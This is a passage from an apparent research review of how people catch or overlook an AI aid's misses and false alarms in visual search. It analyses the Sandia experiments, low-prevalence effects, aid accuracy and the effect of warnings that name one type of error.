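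The response times are consistent with this. When the aid was 70% accurate, correct and wrong answers took about equally long. As accuracy rose, correct answers became faster than wrong ones, as they would if more of them came from people who hadn't checked. But the difference was small, and at 90% accuracy it was significant only by a one-sided test. Matzen and colleagues say they cannot determine who had found the target and who had merely agreed with the aid. Researchers could find out by asking people to click on the target.

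### Giving up the search after a wrong mark

Even a person who checks the mark and rejects it may then search the rest of the image less thoroughly, which psychologists call early quitting. Moher had found that people stopped searching sooner, and missed more targets, when an image contained a conspicuous item unrelated to the task. In 2024, Moher and colleagues tested whether a mark that is sometimes useful has the same effect.

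The analysis included 163 people, who each looked for a T among L-shapes in 300 noisy grey images. A third of the images contained a target. One group saw no marks. The other two groups saw a red circle on every image with a target and on half of the images without one. When there was a target, the circle surrounded it in 75% of images for one group and 25% for the other. Nobody was told how reliable the circles were.

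When a reliable circle surrounded the wrong item, people found only 42% of the targets, compared with 63% in the group without circles. People with unreliable circles found 62%. Reliable circles also shortened searches. On images without a target, people normally took about 4.4 seconds to answer, but the group with reliable circles took 3.3 seconds when a circle appeared and 3.5 seconds when none did. So most of the reduction came from a general habit of searching less, and the circle itself saved only another quarter of a second.

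Quitting the search early may be partly reasonable. Given the proportions in the experiment's design, after a person saw that a reliable circle surrounded an L, there was only about a 20% chance of a target elsewhere. With unreliable circles, the chance was about 43%. People could not have known these numbers, but their estimates at the end showed that they had noticed some difference. Someone who quits early when a reliable circle surrounds an L saves time but misses a few targets, which might be sensible in a laboratory but not in a clinic.

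In the chocolate experiment, when a box marked an intact bar while the fault was elsewhere, people spent 1.6 seconds looking at the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds on equivalent pictures without a box. They overlooked 54% of the faults with the misplaced box and 29% without a box. This supports Huegli and colleagues' suggestion about baggage screeners that a wrong mark can do harm even when people recognise it as wrong.

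Moher and colleagues did not test model misses, because every image with a target had a circle somewhere. But people who had reliable circles also spent less time searching the unmarked images, which would have led them to overlook targets if the aid had missed any. They may have noticed that unmarked images never contained a target, although on average they guessed that about 18% did.

### When false alarms do more harm

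Research on other kinds of automation has often found that false alarms are worse than misses. Researchers distinguish compliance, the readiness to act on an alarm, from reliance, the readiness to assume all is well when there is no alarm. ("Reliance" is narrower here than in "over-reliance", which covers both.) Too much compliance leads people to accept false alarms, and too much reliance leads them to overlook misses. The research that Matzen and colleagues review generally finds that both kinds of error reduce both compliance and reliance, but that false alarms reduce compliance the most.

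Matzen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) in which people performed a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of automated alerts. When the automation tended to miss problems, people monitored the raw data themselves. When it tended to raise false alarms, they had to interrupt their work to evaluate each alert. They performed worse overall with the automation that tended to raise false alarms, and made more errors when its alerts were correct.

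This is consistent with the Sandia results because the two studies measured different things. Matzen and colleagues counted how often people caught each kind of error, while Dixon and colleagues measured how well people did their whole job with an automated system that tended to make one kind. A false alarm that is easy to catch can still hurt overall performance, since it takes time from other work and makes people slower to believe the next alarm. The Sandia participants had no other work and no time limit on each image.

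However, the second task cannot be the whole explanation. Rice and McCarley (2011) studied an aid in a target detection task, which is closer to visual search, and Müller and colleagues cite their work as finding that false alarms did far more harm than misses. Müller and colleagues attribute their own contrary result to the chocolate bars in their task. Any deviation from a perfect bar was a fault, so people who looked at a marked bar could easily tell whether the mark was right. Harmless objects in luggage or natural terrain can look like targets, so a mark on one of them may persuade people to accept a false alarm even after checking it.

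Misses and false alarms had more similar effects on accuracy in a counting task. *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert, 2024) describes an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers counted sea creatures in aquarium pictures, with about 36 people in each condition. Their counts were off by an average of 3.7 without boxes and 1.5 with a correct box around every creature. The average error was 2.5 when the researchers added enough wrong boxes to double the total, and 2.2 when they removed half of the correct boxes. Both results were significantly worse than with correct boxes, but the researchers did not compare the two with each other, and the difference is small. Extra boxes also increased the average time per picture from 17 to 22 seconds, while missing boxes did not significantly change it.

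This is weak evidence that false alarms are worse, but it shows that misses needn't be much harder to deal with. The researchers chose clear pictures with creatures large enough to recognise, so people could see many of the unmarked ones without much searching. Trust ratings for the system fell from 64 out of 100 with correct boxes to 29 with extra boxes and 24 with missing ones, which suggests people noticed both kinds of error.

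People also judge some misses more leniently than others. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed participants image sequences in which a simulated AI highlighted people near railway tracks, and asked them to rate its performance from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, 33 participants gave an average rating of 95 when the AI highlighted everyone, 66 when it missed people who were relatively hard to see or recognise, and 54 when it missed people in plain sight. In the second experiment, 33 other participants gave an average rating of 79 when the AI raised false alarms and 65 when it missed such hard-to-spot people.

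Danger mattered even more than visibility. Participants rated the AI 36 when it missed hard-to-see people on the tracks right in front of the train and 82 when it missed hard-to-see people far away and clear of the tracks, although the instructions had explained that the AI could not assess risk. These ratings show how people judge errors they have seen, not how often they would find them in a search. But if people excuse a miss because the target was hard to see, noticing it may do little to make them search harder next time, though Müller did not test this.

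### Which tasks make misses harder to catch

Whether people overlook a model's miss depends most on how visible the unmarked target is. In the first chocolate experiment, people were wrong on about 4% of the pictures with air bubbles or nuts and 45% of those with fractures. If a classifier missed only nuts, people would catch nearly all of its misses with or without warnings.

People can reject a false alarm more easily when the mark shows them where to look and the marked item is easy to tell from a target. A box around a single letter meets both conditions, but the red frame that Rieger and colleagues put around whole bags doesn't show where in the bag to look. A box around an ambiguous patch of breast tissue shows the location, but the patch is hard to judge, so a reader may examine it closely and still accept a false alarm.

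Finally, the harm from false alarms depends on how many there are and what else the person has to do. A person with one image and no time limit can easily dismiss a wrong mark, but this is harder for someone who is also operating a vehicle or working through hundreds of alerts. The Sandia task had small marks, faint targets and no competing work, all of which favour catching false alarms over misses. We should therefore expect a gap smaller than around 30 points in tasks where the marks are harder to judge or the targets easier to see. False alarms may do more damage overall than misses when they keep interrupting other work.

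## Accurate models and rare errors

People often miss targets that seldom appear. An accurate aid seldom makes errors, so people should often miss those too. For their second experiment, Matzen and colleagues predicted that people would become less likely to notice the aid's errors as it became more accurate, which would make human checking less effective.

Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people miss rare targets, but a rare error is not quite the same as a rare target. The Sandia experiments gave conflicting results on whether people catch a smaller share of errors when the aid is more accurate.

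### The low-prevalence effect

People miss more targets in visual search when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The best-known early evidence comes from *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). In that study, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and that drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare.

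Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed two causes. One is a lower quitting threshold, so people give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. The other is a stricter criterion for judging that an item is a target. In the Sandia pictures, someone affected in both ways might look at six letters instead of ten and mistake a faint T among those six for an L. Sensitivity did not change with prevalence in their experiments.

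In July 2026, Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons of low (1% to 30%) and medium (40% to 60%) target prevalence from 29 publications. Searchers' criterion for reporting a target was stricter at low prevalence by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. The true average may be smaller than 1.8, because shifts tended to be larger in small studies and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

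Caruso and colleagues' main new finding is that the shift was almost one standard deviation larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. They suggest that when targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that "absent" was correct, so people learn to expect no target. Without feedback, people have to work out for themselves how rare targets are. Two of the recent experiments they review, one on road hazards and one on cancerous blood cells, found no low-prevalence effect when people got no feedback. The Sandia participants also got no feedback, so rarity may have influenced them less than it does people in many laboratory studies.

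People don't always stop early when targets are rare. Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026), in *No stone unturned*, asked people to rotate virtual cubes and look for a T on one of the faces. People missed more targets when 10% of the displays contained one than when 50% did. But on displays without a target, they searched for about as long and uncovered about as many faces at both rates. When a search requires people to move things, they may feel obliged to check everything and still overlook what they uncover.

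### Rare targets and rare errors

In the second Sandia experiment, 60% of the images contained a target no matter how accurate the aid was, so someone who ignored the blue squares would have had no reason to expect fewer targets when the aid was more accurate. In terms of how often images contained targets, the low-prevalence effect is therefore only an analogy for what happens when the aid's errors are rare.

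The analogy applies directly if people treat images with and without a square as two separate tasks. Every list had 72 images with a square and 48 without, with equal numbers of misses, false alarms and combined errors. The table shows what this implies for each version of the aid.

| Accuracy of the aid | Errors of each type | Unmarked images that contain a target | Squares around the wrong letter |
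|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 42% | 56% |
| 60% | 16 | 33% | 44% |
| 70% | 12 | 25% | 33% |
| 80% | 8 | 17% | 22% |
| 90% | 4 | 8% | 11% |
| 95% | 2 | 4% | 6% |

Targets became rare among the unmarked images. A person who noticed this would probably search those images less and demand more evidence before answering "present", as people do in an ordinary search for rare targets. She would then overlook more of the targets the model missed.

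On its own, the low-prevalence effect should help people catch false alarms, because it makes them more willing to answer "absent", which is the correct answer to a false alarm. But Ts became more common among the marked letters as accuracy rose, from 44% at the lowest accuracy to 94% at the highest, and common targets have the opposite effect to rare ones. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one study it describes, they raised false alarms on more than half of the target-free images when 90% of all images contained a target. Someone who has seen dozens of correct squares may likewise come to accept a square without looking closely at the letter inside.

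Experiments where people look for common and rare targets at the same time are a closer parallel to the Sandia task. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, 12 people searched both for specific objects and for anything that belonged to certain categories. When the specific objects were four times as common, people missed 5% of them and 37.5% of the category targets. Rarity explains only part of this difference, because category targets were harder to find even when both kinds were equally common. People then missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific objects, so rarity seems to have added about 15 points to the miss rate for category targets. Finding plenty of common targets evidently doesn't keep people alert to rare ones, which suggests that finding plenty of marked Ts wouldn't keep them alert to unmarked ones.

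The rarest errors at Sandia were also not very rare. At 95% accuracy, each type of error appeared on two of the 120 images, or 1.7%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items may also have been harder to recognise, but a Sandia error would have counted as common in that game, so the Sandia experiments may understate how badly people do with an aid that hardly ever fails.

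An accurate aid could also shorten searches for a reason unrelated to how rare its errors are. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, point out that without feedback, people know about the targets they found but not those they missed, so they may judge how long a search should take by how long their successful ones took. The researchers tested this by choosing when to secretly insert a target near where a person was looking, and found that detection times did affect when people quit. A correct blue square makes finding a T almost instant, so people who find most targets that way might conclude that a few seconds is long enough for an unmarked image too.

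### Six levels of accuracy

In the second Sandia experiment, people were right on 87% of the images when the aid was right on 50%. Their scores rose to 88%, 91%, 93%, 96% and 97% as the aid's accuracy rose to 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. People did better even with the worst aid than with none, which is surprising because *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research suggesting that automation may do more harm than good once its reliability falls below about 70% to 75%. Even an unreliable aid may have helped because people could dismiss a wrong square at a glance, while a correct one saved them a difficult search.

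The overall scores are poor evidence that people checked the aid's answers, because someone who simply copied the 95% accurate aid would also have scored 97%. The share of the aid's false alarms that people caught did not fall steadily as the aid became more accurate. It was 94% at 70% accuracy, 97% at 80% and 89% at 90%. Matzen and colleagues found that people caught significantly fewer false alarms at 95% accuracy, the highest level, than at 50%, the lowest. But each person at 95% saw only two false alarms, so the result rests on about 70 answers, and a few careless people could have produced it.

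Matzen and colleagues conclude that the model's misses, which were hard to catch at any accuracy level, showed little or no such decline. But in their averages, the share of misses caught was 15 percentage points lower at 90% accuracy than at 80%. That drop is about twice its standard error, a borderline result that makes a decline more plausible than their conclusion suggests.

They also took the faster answers with better aids as a sign that people accepted the output without examining the image. Average times don't show this, because the number of correctly marked targets rose from 32 to 68 as the aid improved, and people answer images with correctly marked targets quickly even if they check every square. A better measure would be how long people spent on unmarked images at each level of the aid's accuracy.

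People who catch a smaller share of an aid's errors may still let fewer through if the aid makes fewer errors. With the 70% aid, people overlooked about four of the 12 misses, and with the 90% aid, about two of four. Even if they had overlooked all four, they would have overlooked no more than with the 70% aid. So if the prediction is correct, a more accurate aid helps less than its accuracy suggests, but this is not a reason to prefer a less accurate one.

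Research on other kinds of automation supports the prediction. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study that varied the reliability of an automated system. People detected more of the system's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

### The pattern does not repeat

The fourth and fifth Sandia experiments used the same lists at 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy and added one screen of instructions. The table shows the share of errors people caught, averaged over the instructions in each experiment.

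| | Aid 70% accurate | Aid 80% accurate | Aid 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, second experiment | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| False alarms, fourth experiment | 53% | 40% | 56% |
| False alarms, fifth experiment | 40% | 55% | 54% |
| Misses, second experiment | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| Misses, fourth experiment | 36% | 28% | 34% |
| Misses, fifth experiment | 28% | 32% | 37% |

In the fourth experiment, people caught significantly more false alarms when the aid was 90% accurate than when it was 80% accurate. In the fifth, they caught significantly more at both 80% and 90% than at 70%. Both results contradict the prediction. The aid's accuracy had no significant effect on how many misses people caught in either experiment.

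Matzen and colleagues point to recruitment, since only the second experiment required the "master" qualification. The later participants did worse on the aid's errors in general, and the researchers argue that this is why their performance did not always fall further as the aid's accuracy rose. This could explain performance staying flat, but not rising. Performance also had plenty of room to fall, since people still caught at least 40% of the false alarms.

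Most of these people seem to have caught either nearly all of the false alarms or nearly none, which suggests a better version of the explanation. Someone who copies every square will do so whether the aid is right 70% or 90% of the time, so a group's average depends mainly on how many copyists it contains. The groups that caught fewer false alarms probably just had more copyists, because scores on the combined errors, which copyists get right by accident, were significantly higher at exactly the same accuracy levels. These were 80% in the fourth experiment, compared with 90%, and 70% in the fifth, compared with both higher levels.

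It is unclear why they had more. With about 100 people at each level of accuracy, chance could easily move an average by five points, but it is less likely to explain a gap of 15. Excluding people who scored below 60% doesn't explain it either. Careless participants reach that score more easily with a better aid, so the exclusion should have left more of them in the 90% groups and produced the decline that Matzen and colleagues expected.

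The qualification does not account for everything either. In the third experiment, which also did not require it, people caught a significantly smaller share of the misses at 90% accuracy than at 70% when misses made up two thirds of the errors. But when false alarms made up two thirds, people caught significantly more of them at 90% than at 70%. Matzen and colleagues mention two earlier studies that found masters and other workers comparable. Giving both kinds of worker the same lists with the same instructions would settle the matter, but none of the five experiments did this.

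The Sandia results therefore only partly support the prediction. People overlooked many errors at every level of accuracy, but a more accurate aid made them overlook a larger share of errors only sometimes.

### Estimates of the aid's accuracy

Nobody told the participants how accurate the aid was, so a better aid could make them less careful only if they noticed that it was better. At the end of the second experiment, they estimated how often the aid had been right. Of the 208 people, 68 were correct, 98 guessed too low and 42 guessed too high. The answer choices went up in steps of ten, so people who had seen the 95% aid could not choose the exact figure. Low guesses are common in other research too. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people expect automation to be perfect and therefore give its errors too much weight.

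Many people overestimated the accuracy of the aid that was right on half of the images. They answered correctly on 67.0% of its errors, compared with 85.0% for people who judged its accuracy correctly and 78.5% for people who underestimated it. Nearly all of this difference came from images with an unmarked target, because everyone in this condition caught almost all of the false alarms. If people caught 97% of the false alarms, those who overestimated the aid were right on about half of the 40 images with an unmarked target, and those who judged it correctly were right on almost 80%.

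People could have overestimated the aid's accuracy because they overlooked some of its errors, even if their opinion of it never affected their search. They gave their estimates at the end, and without feedback their only evidence about the aid was the errors they had noticed. Someone who overlooked 20 of its 60 errors would think it was right on 80 of the 120 images, and would estimate its accuracy at about 67% when it was actually 50%.

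Matzen and colleagues give both accounts. When they report the result, they write that people who overestimated the aid failed to search the rest of the image. In their general discussion, they write that some participants noticed fewer errors and therefore overestimated the aid. Both may be true, since a person who overlooks a few errors early may come to trust the aid, search less and overlook more. Or some people may be more diligent, so they find more targets and keep better track of the aid's performance. All three groups did equally well on images where the aid was correct, but this doesn't rule out a difference in diligence, because those images were easy for anyone who followed the aid.

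The comparison also involves only about 35 people in three groups. To find out whether a high opinion of the aid makes people search less, researchers would have to randomly assign them different expectations before they start.

### Fatigue and lapses of attention

The effects of rare errors are easy to confuse with the effects of long hours, because people who monitor reliable machines usually face both. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the two separately, saying that people are least likely to catch an aid's errors when the aid has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* similarly distinguishes the decline in vigilance with time on a task from the complacency of people who work with highly reliable automation.

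The decline over time may matter less in image search than in the tasks where researchers first studied it. In those tasks, people watched for brief signals and could miss one for good if their attention lapsed for a moment. A screening image, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes, stays in view until the reader moves on. Motivation may also limit the decline. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota cite research suggesting that the decline found in laboratories may not occur when professionals read mammograms in a clinic.

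The Sandia experiments provide little evidence about fatigue. People without an aid took about five seconds per image, or around ten minutes for all 120 images, and people with an aid were faster. Every group also saw the same number of images, so time on the task cannot explain differences between levels of aid accuracy, unless a more accurate aid is more boring to work with.

However, attention can drift within ten minutes. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of the images. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, a stricter criterion and early quitting do not fully explain the low-prevalence effect. An aid that is nearly always right might also let users' minds wander, but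 the Sandia researchers did not measure this.

It would help to know what people do after they notice an error. They might check the next few images more carefully, then relax as the aid keeps getting images right. The 95% aid gave about 16 correct outputs between errors on average, compared with about one for the 50% aid. The long gaps between a more accurate aid's errors might therefore do harm, even if each error people notice makes them more careful for a while.

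The Sandia data cannot easily show whether this happened, because the images were in random order, so one person might see two errors in a row and another might go 50 images without one. Researchers could compare images that came soon after an error with later ones, but there were as few as six errors per person. Also, people who notice an error tend to be careful and would probably have done well on the following images anyway. Matzen and colleagues suggest an experiment that varies both the number of errors and the number of images between them.

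## Warnings that name one type of error

If people overlook an aid's errors, an obvious response is to tell them which errors to look for. A sentence in the instructions costs almost nothing, and nobody has to change the software. The argument that it should work has three premises:

1. People overlook the aid's errors because they don't check its output.
2. A warning changes what they check.
3. People who check will find the error.

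Another reason to name only one type of error is that checking the squares and searching the unmarked images are separate tasks, and the second takes far longer. Someone who won't do both could at least do the one that matters more. Matzen and colleagues point out that which task matters more depends on the field. Overlooking a tumour can be catastrophic, but in other fields false alarms take a lot of resources to deal with.

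The argument fails if any of its premises is false. People may be searching the unmarked images but missing the targets, in which case they are already doing what the warning recommends. They may read the warning and search as they did before. Or they may search more and still mistake a faint T for an L.

### Two experiments, six instructions

Matzen and colleagues planned their fourth and fifth experiments together and ran them at the same time to compare the instructions in both. They reused the second experiment's lists in which the aid was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of the images. About 100 people received each of the six instructions.

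Everyone first read the same four screens, which included a brief explanation of the errors the aid could make. Only the fifth screen varied, though it always began by repeating that the aid could be wrong and that people should judge each image for themselves. The table gives the rest of that screen.

| Instruction | Images described as most important | What else people read |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (fourth experiment) | All | Do your best on all images, "regardless of whether the machine learning model is accurate or inaccurate" |
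| Target-present emphasis (fourth) | Those with a T | The same request, for images with a T |
| Target-absent emphasis (fourth) | Those without a T | The same request, for images without a T |
| General warning (fifth) | All | The model may miss a T or box something else, so "be on the lookout for model errors" |
| Miss warning (fifth) | Those with a T | The model may miss a T, which is "the most concerning type of error", so look out for this, especially if there is no square or it is in the wrong place |
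| False-alarm warning (fifth) | Those without a T | The model may box something that isn't a T, which is the most concerning type of error, so look out for this |

For each warning, the fourth experiment has a counterpart that gives the same images the same importance but doesn't ask people to look for errors. The miss warning, for example, is the target-present emphasis with a warning added. Comparing the two separates the effect of naming an error from the effect of saying that some images matter more than others.

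The researchers realised that people could interpret the emphasis on "target present" images in two ways, because someone looking at an image can see whether it has a square but not whether it contains a target. She might take the emphasis to mean images with squares and check the squares more carefully, which would help her catch false alarms. Or she might take it to mean every image that really contains a T, and search the images without squares for targets the aid had missed. The emphasis on "target absent" images is ambiguous in the same way.

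Matzen and colleagues expected most people to go by the squares, so they predicted that the target-present emphasis would help with false alarms and combined errors, and the target-absent emphasis with misses. They wrote the warnings to remove the ambiguity and predicted that each specific warning would help with the error it named. If these predictions were right, telling people that target-absent images mattered most would help them catch misses in the fourth experiment but false alarms in the fifth. If people went by the true contents of the images instead, the two experiments should give similar results.

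### The effect of adding a warning

The next table shows the share of errors people caught. Matzen and colleagues report this share separately for each of the aid's three accuracy levels, and the table gives the simple average.

| Images described as most important | Misses, no warning | Misses, with warning | False alarms, no warning | False alarms, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (general warning) | 26% | 37% | 43% | 59% |
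| Those with a T (miss warning) | 31% | 31% | 49% | 43% |
| Those without a T (false-alarm warning) | 42% | 29% | 57% | 47% |

Neither specific warning helped people catch the error it named. The miss warning made practically no difference at any level of the aid's accuracy. People who received it caught 30%, 31% and 32% of the aid's misses as its accuracy rose, compared with 28%, 29% and 35% for people who read only that target-present images mattered most. People who received the false-alarm warning caught a smaller share of false alarms than people who received its counterpart, but the difference was not significant.

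Only the general warning was associated with better detection than its counterpart, and the difference was significant for both types of error. In the fifth experiment, people who received the general warning also caught more false alarms than people warned specifically about false alarms (59% versus 47%), though that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

The general warning named both types of error, so it was no vaguer than the others about what could go wrong. Unlike them, it left neither type out and did not rank one above the other. The specific warnings were also long. The false-alarm warning combined a statement about images with one about errors, and it came at the end of a screen of nearly 150 words, where the sentence in bold was about which images mattered most. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and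 Matute (2026) suggest trying a plain message about possible errors instead of one with percentages, because a simpler message may be easier to take in.

Matzen and colleagues conclude in their abstract that specific warnings had "very little impact" on performance. That fairly describes the miss warning's effect on misses. The false-alarm warning is harder to assess because people who received it did significantly worse on a type of error it didn't mention.

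### A cost for the error the warning leaves out

People who received the false-alarm warning caught 29% of the misses, while those who read only that target-absent images mattered most caught 42%. Matzen and colleagues suggest that the warning drew people's attention to the squares, so they searched the unmarked images less thoroughly.

Research on unexpected events has found a similar pattern. In a well-known film, a person in a gorilla suit walks into the middle of the action, and about half of viewers don't notice. *Monkeying around with the gorillas in our midst* (2010) describes a new version in which a curtain also changes colour and a player leaves the scene. In that study, people who knew about such films consistently spotted the gorilla but were slightly less likely than other viewers to notice the other two events. Knowing that something unexpected might happen helped them notice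 only the event they already knew about.

The Sandia results look different when broken down by the aid's accuracy. The table compares the two groups who were told that target-absent images mattered most.

| | Aid 70% accurate | Aid 80% accurate | Aid 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, no warning | 51% | 36% | 38% |
| Misses, false-alarm warning | 19% | 31% | 38% |
| False alarms, no warning | 69% | 44% | 58% |
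| False alarms, false-alarm warning | 29% | 55% | 56% |

Almost all of the difference in misses comes from the groups with the 70% accurate aid. In the same groups, people with the false-alarm warning also caught far fewer false alarms. If the warning had shifted their attention from the unmarked images to the squares, they should have caught more false alarms.

Both gaps at 70% are about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. But they seem to reflect a difference in how many people checked anything, since someone who copies the aid's answers repeats both types of error. The false-alarm warning may have discouraged people from checking, or the two groups may have contained different kinds of worker. Neither explanation accounts for the lack of a difference at 90%.

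How harmful the false-alarm warning appears also depends on the comparison. People who received the neutral instruction caught 26% of the misses, slightly fewer than people with the false-alarm warning. So the results don't show that adding a false-alarm warning to neutral instructions would do harm. They suggest that people told to focus on target-absent images did better on misses, and that this advantage disappeared when the researchers added a warning about something else.

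At Sandia, people given a specific warning caught fewer of the errors it left out than people given the general warning, by eight points for misses and 15 for false alarms, though only the difference for false alarms was significant. They also caught fewer of the errors it named, by six points for misses and 12 for false alarms. If naming one type of error had only moved attention from the other, people should have caught more of the named errors, just as viewers who knew about the gorilla were more likely to notice it. The specific warnings seem instead to have been less effective for both named and unnamed errors.

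### Why the target-absent emphasis may have helped

People who read that target-absent images mattered most caught 42% of the misses. This was the best result for misses, although the instruction didn't mention the aid's errors as something to look for. It was significantly higher than the neutral group's 26%, but not significantly higher than the target-present group's 31%.

This is odd if we take the instruction literally. An image with a model miss contains a target, so it is not one of the images described as important. Someone trying to get every target-absent image right should avoid saying "present" when there is no T. She would then be more cautious about reporting a faint T in an unmarked image and would catch fewer of the model's misses.

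Matzen and colleagues think that people used the squares to decide which images were important. When a person saw no square, she assumed that the image probably had no target, and searched it to make sure. Sometimes she found a T that the aid had missed.

Response times support this account. When people given the target-absent emphasis overlooked a model miss, they took longer to answer than people in the other two groups of the fourth experiment did. They also took longer than when they caught a miss, just as unaided people take longer when they search a whole image without finding the target. Under the other instructions, wrong answers to misses were not slower than correct ones. So, compared with the other groups, more of their failures came from looking for the T without finding it rather than from not looking.

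Some of the results fit less well. This group also caught more false alarms than the neutral group, 57% compared with 43%. The difference wasn't significant, but if it is real, they were checking squares more carefully too, and the instruction may simply have made them more conscientious. Their advantage over the neutral group in catching misses shrank as the aid became more accurate, from 23 points with the 70% accurate aid to 16 and then eight, though the interaction between instruction and accuracy wasn't significant.

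The matching prediction for the target-present emphasis failed. That emphasis should have led people to check the squares and catch more false alarms, but they did only about six points better than the neutral group, and the difference was not significant. Matzen and colleagues explain that false alarms were already easy to identify. That was true for anyone who looked, but people in the neutral group still accepted more than half of them, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

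The target-absent emphasis may have done better than the miss warning because people could connect it to something visible. If an image had no square, they could take it to be an important one. Under the miss warning, they had to watch for a target in images with no square or with a square in the wrong place. Any image might be one of these, so following the warning fully meant doing the whole task.

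If this is right, an instruction such as "search every image that has no square" might work better than either. It would tell people what to do and give them a visible cue for when to do it, so they wouldn't have to work out which check would reveal a miss. Neither experiment tested such an instruction.

### Do general warnings help with misses?

Matzen and colleagues appear to give two answers about whether warnings improve performance on misses. When they discuss the fifth experiment, they write that warning people about errors did not help with misses. In their general discussion, they write that warning people about errors in general improved performance on both false alarms and misses.

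The two statements rest on different comparisons. The first comparison is between the three warnings in the fifth experiment, where people caught 37% of the misses with the general warning, 31% with the miss warning and 29% with the false-alarm warning. These differences were not significant. Everyone in that experiment received a warning, so this comparison can show only whether the wording matters. The second comparison is between the general warning and the neutral instruction in the fourth experiment, and it tests whether a general warning helps. The 11-point difference was significant.

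The benefit of the general warning was also fairly consistent. At all three accuracy levels, people who received it caught more misses than the neutral group (by 7, 15 and 11 points) and more false alarms (by 8, 31 and 8 points). The evidence that the false-alarm warning did harm is weaker, because it comes almost entirely from one accuracy level.

However, the neutral group may be a misleadingly low baseline, because it caught the smallest share of misses of all six groups. In the third experiment, where people read no fifth screen, those who saw a mixture of misses and false alarms caught about 38% of the misses and 66% of the false alarms on average. These workers, who also lacked the "master" qualification, did at least as well without the warning as people in the fifth experiment did with it.

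The comparison is loose because the lists in the third experiment had a different mix of errors and more targets. But if the neutral group happened to contain many people who copied the aid, that explains part of the apparent benefit of the general warning. The same applies to the apparent benefit of the target-absent emphasis, which the researchers also compared with this group.

There is also little sign that any instruction improved overall performance. Averaged over the three accuracy levels, people were right on 87% or 88% of the images under each of the six instructions, partly because errors were only a small part of each list. People who stop copying the aid also lose the points they got by accident on combined errors, unless they find the real target. Some may also have started to report Ts that weren't there. The averages are too rough to tell how much each of these mattered, but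 they are a reason to judge an instruction by more than one type of error.

### What the null result can rule out

A warning may have had a real effect that the experiments were too small to detect. For misses, the standard deviation between people in the share they caught was about 36 percentage points, and about 100 people received each instruction. The standard error of the difference between two instructions is therefore

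36 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 5 points.

For a study to have an 80% chance of finding a true effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which here is about 14 percentage points. The study would probably have found the effect of a warning that raised the detection of misses from 31% to 45%, but probably not one that raised it only to 38%. Matzen and colleagues also corrected for multiple comparisons, which raises the threshold a little further.

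The observed difference between the miss warning and the target-present emphasis was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to +10 percentage points. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a useful one is still possible. If five people each worked through a list with eight missed targets, a ten-point benefit would mean they caught four more of them in total. Many organisations would add a sentence of instructions for a benefit of that size.

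The results for false alarms are even less precise. People tended to catch nearly all or nearly none of them, so the standard deviation was about 46 points and the standard error of a difference was 6.5. The experiments could therefore reliably find only effects of about 18 points or more. For the false-alarm warning compared with the target-absent emphasis, the interval is about −23 to +2 points, so any benefit over that emphasis is probably small. Compared with the neutral group, the interval is about −9 to +16, so a larger benefit is possible.

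Low statistical power also casts some doubt on the significant differences. If a study can reliably detect only effects of 14 points or more, smaller effects reach significance mainly when chance exaggerates them. The 11-point benefit of the general warning for misses and the 12-point harm from the false-alarm warning are both below 14 points, so the true differences may well be smaller.

Matzen and colleagues recommend a longer task with more errors per person, but this would help only a little because most of the variation comes from differences between people. People had four to 12 misses each, and even an unlimited number would reduce the standard deviation only from about 36 to about 34 points. Recruiting more people would help more, but halving the smallest effect that the study could reliably find would take about 400 people for each instruction. A cheaper option is to have everyone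 do part of the task before reading the warning and part after it, so that researchers can compare each person's two results. A control group would read a neutral screen instead.

Inattentive participants may also have diluted the effect of the warnings. Participants earned two dollars whatever their score, and about half seem to have accepted nearly every false alarm. People who don't look inside a square are unlikely to read a fifth screen of instructions carefully. If half of a group ignored the warning and the other half improved by 20 points, the average would rise by only ten points, and the experiment would have about an even chance of detecting that rise.

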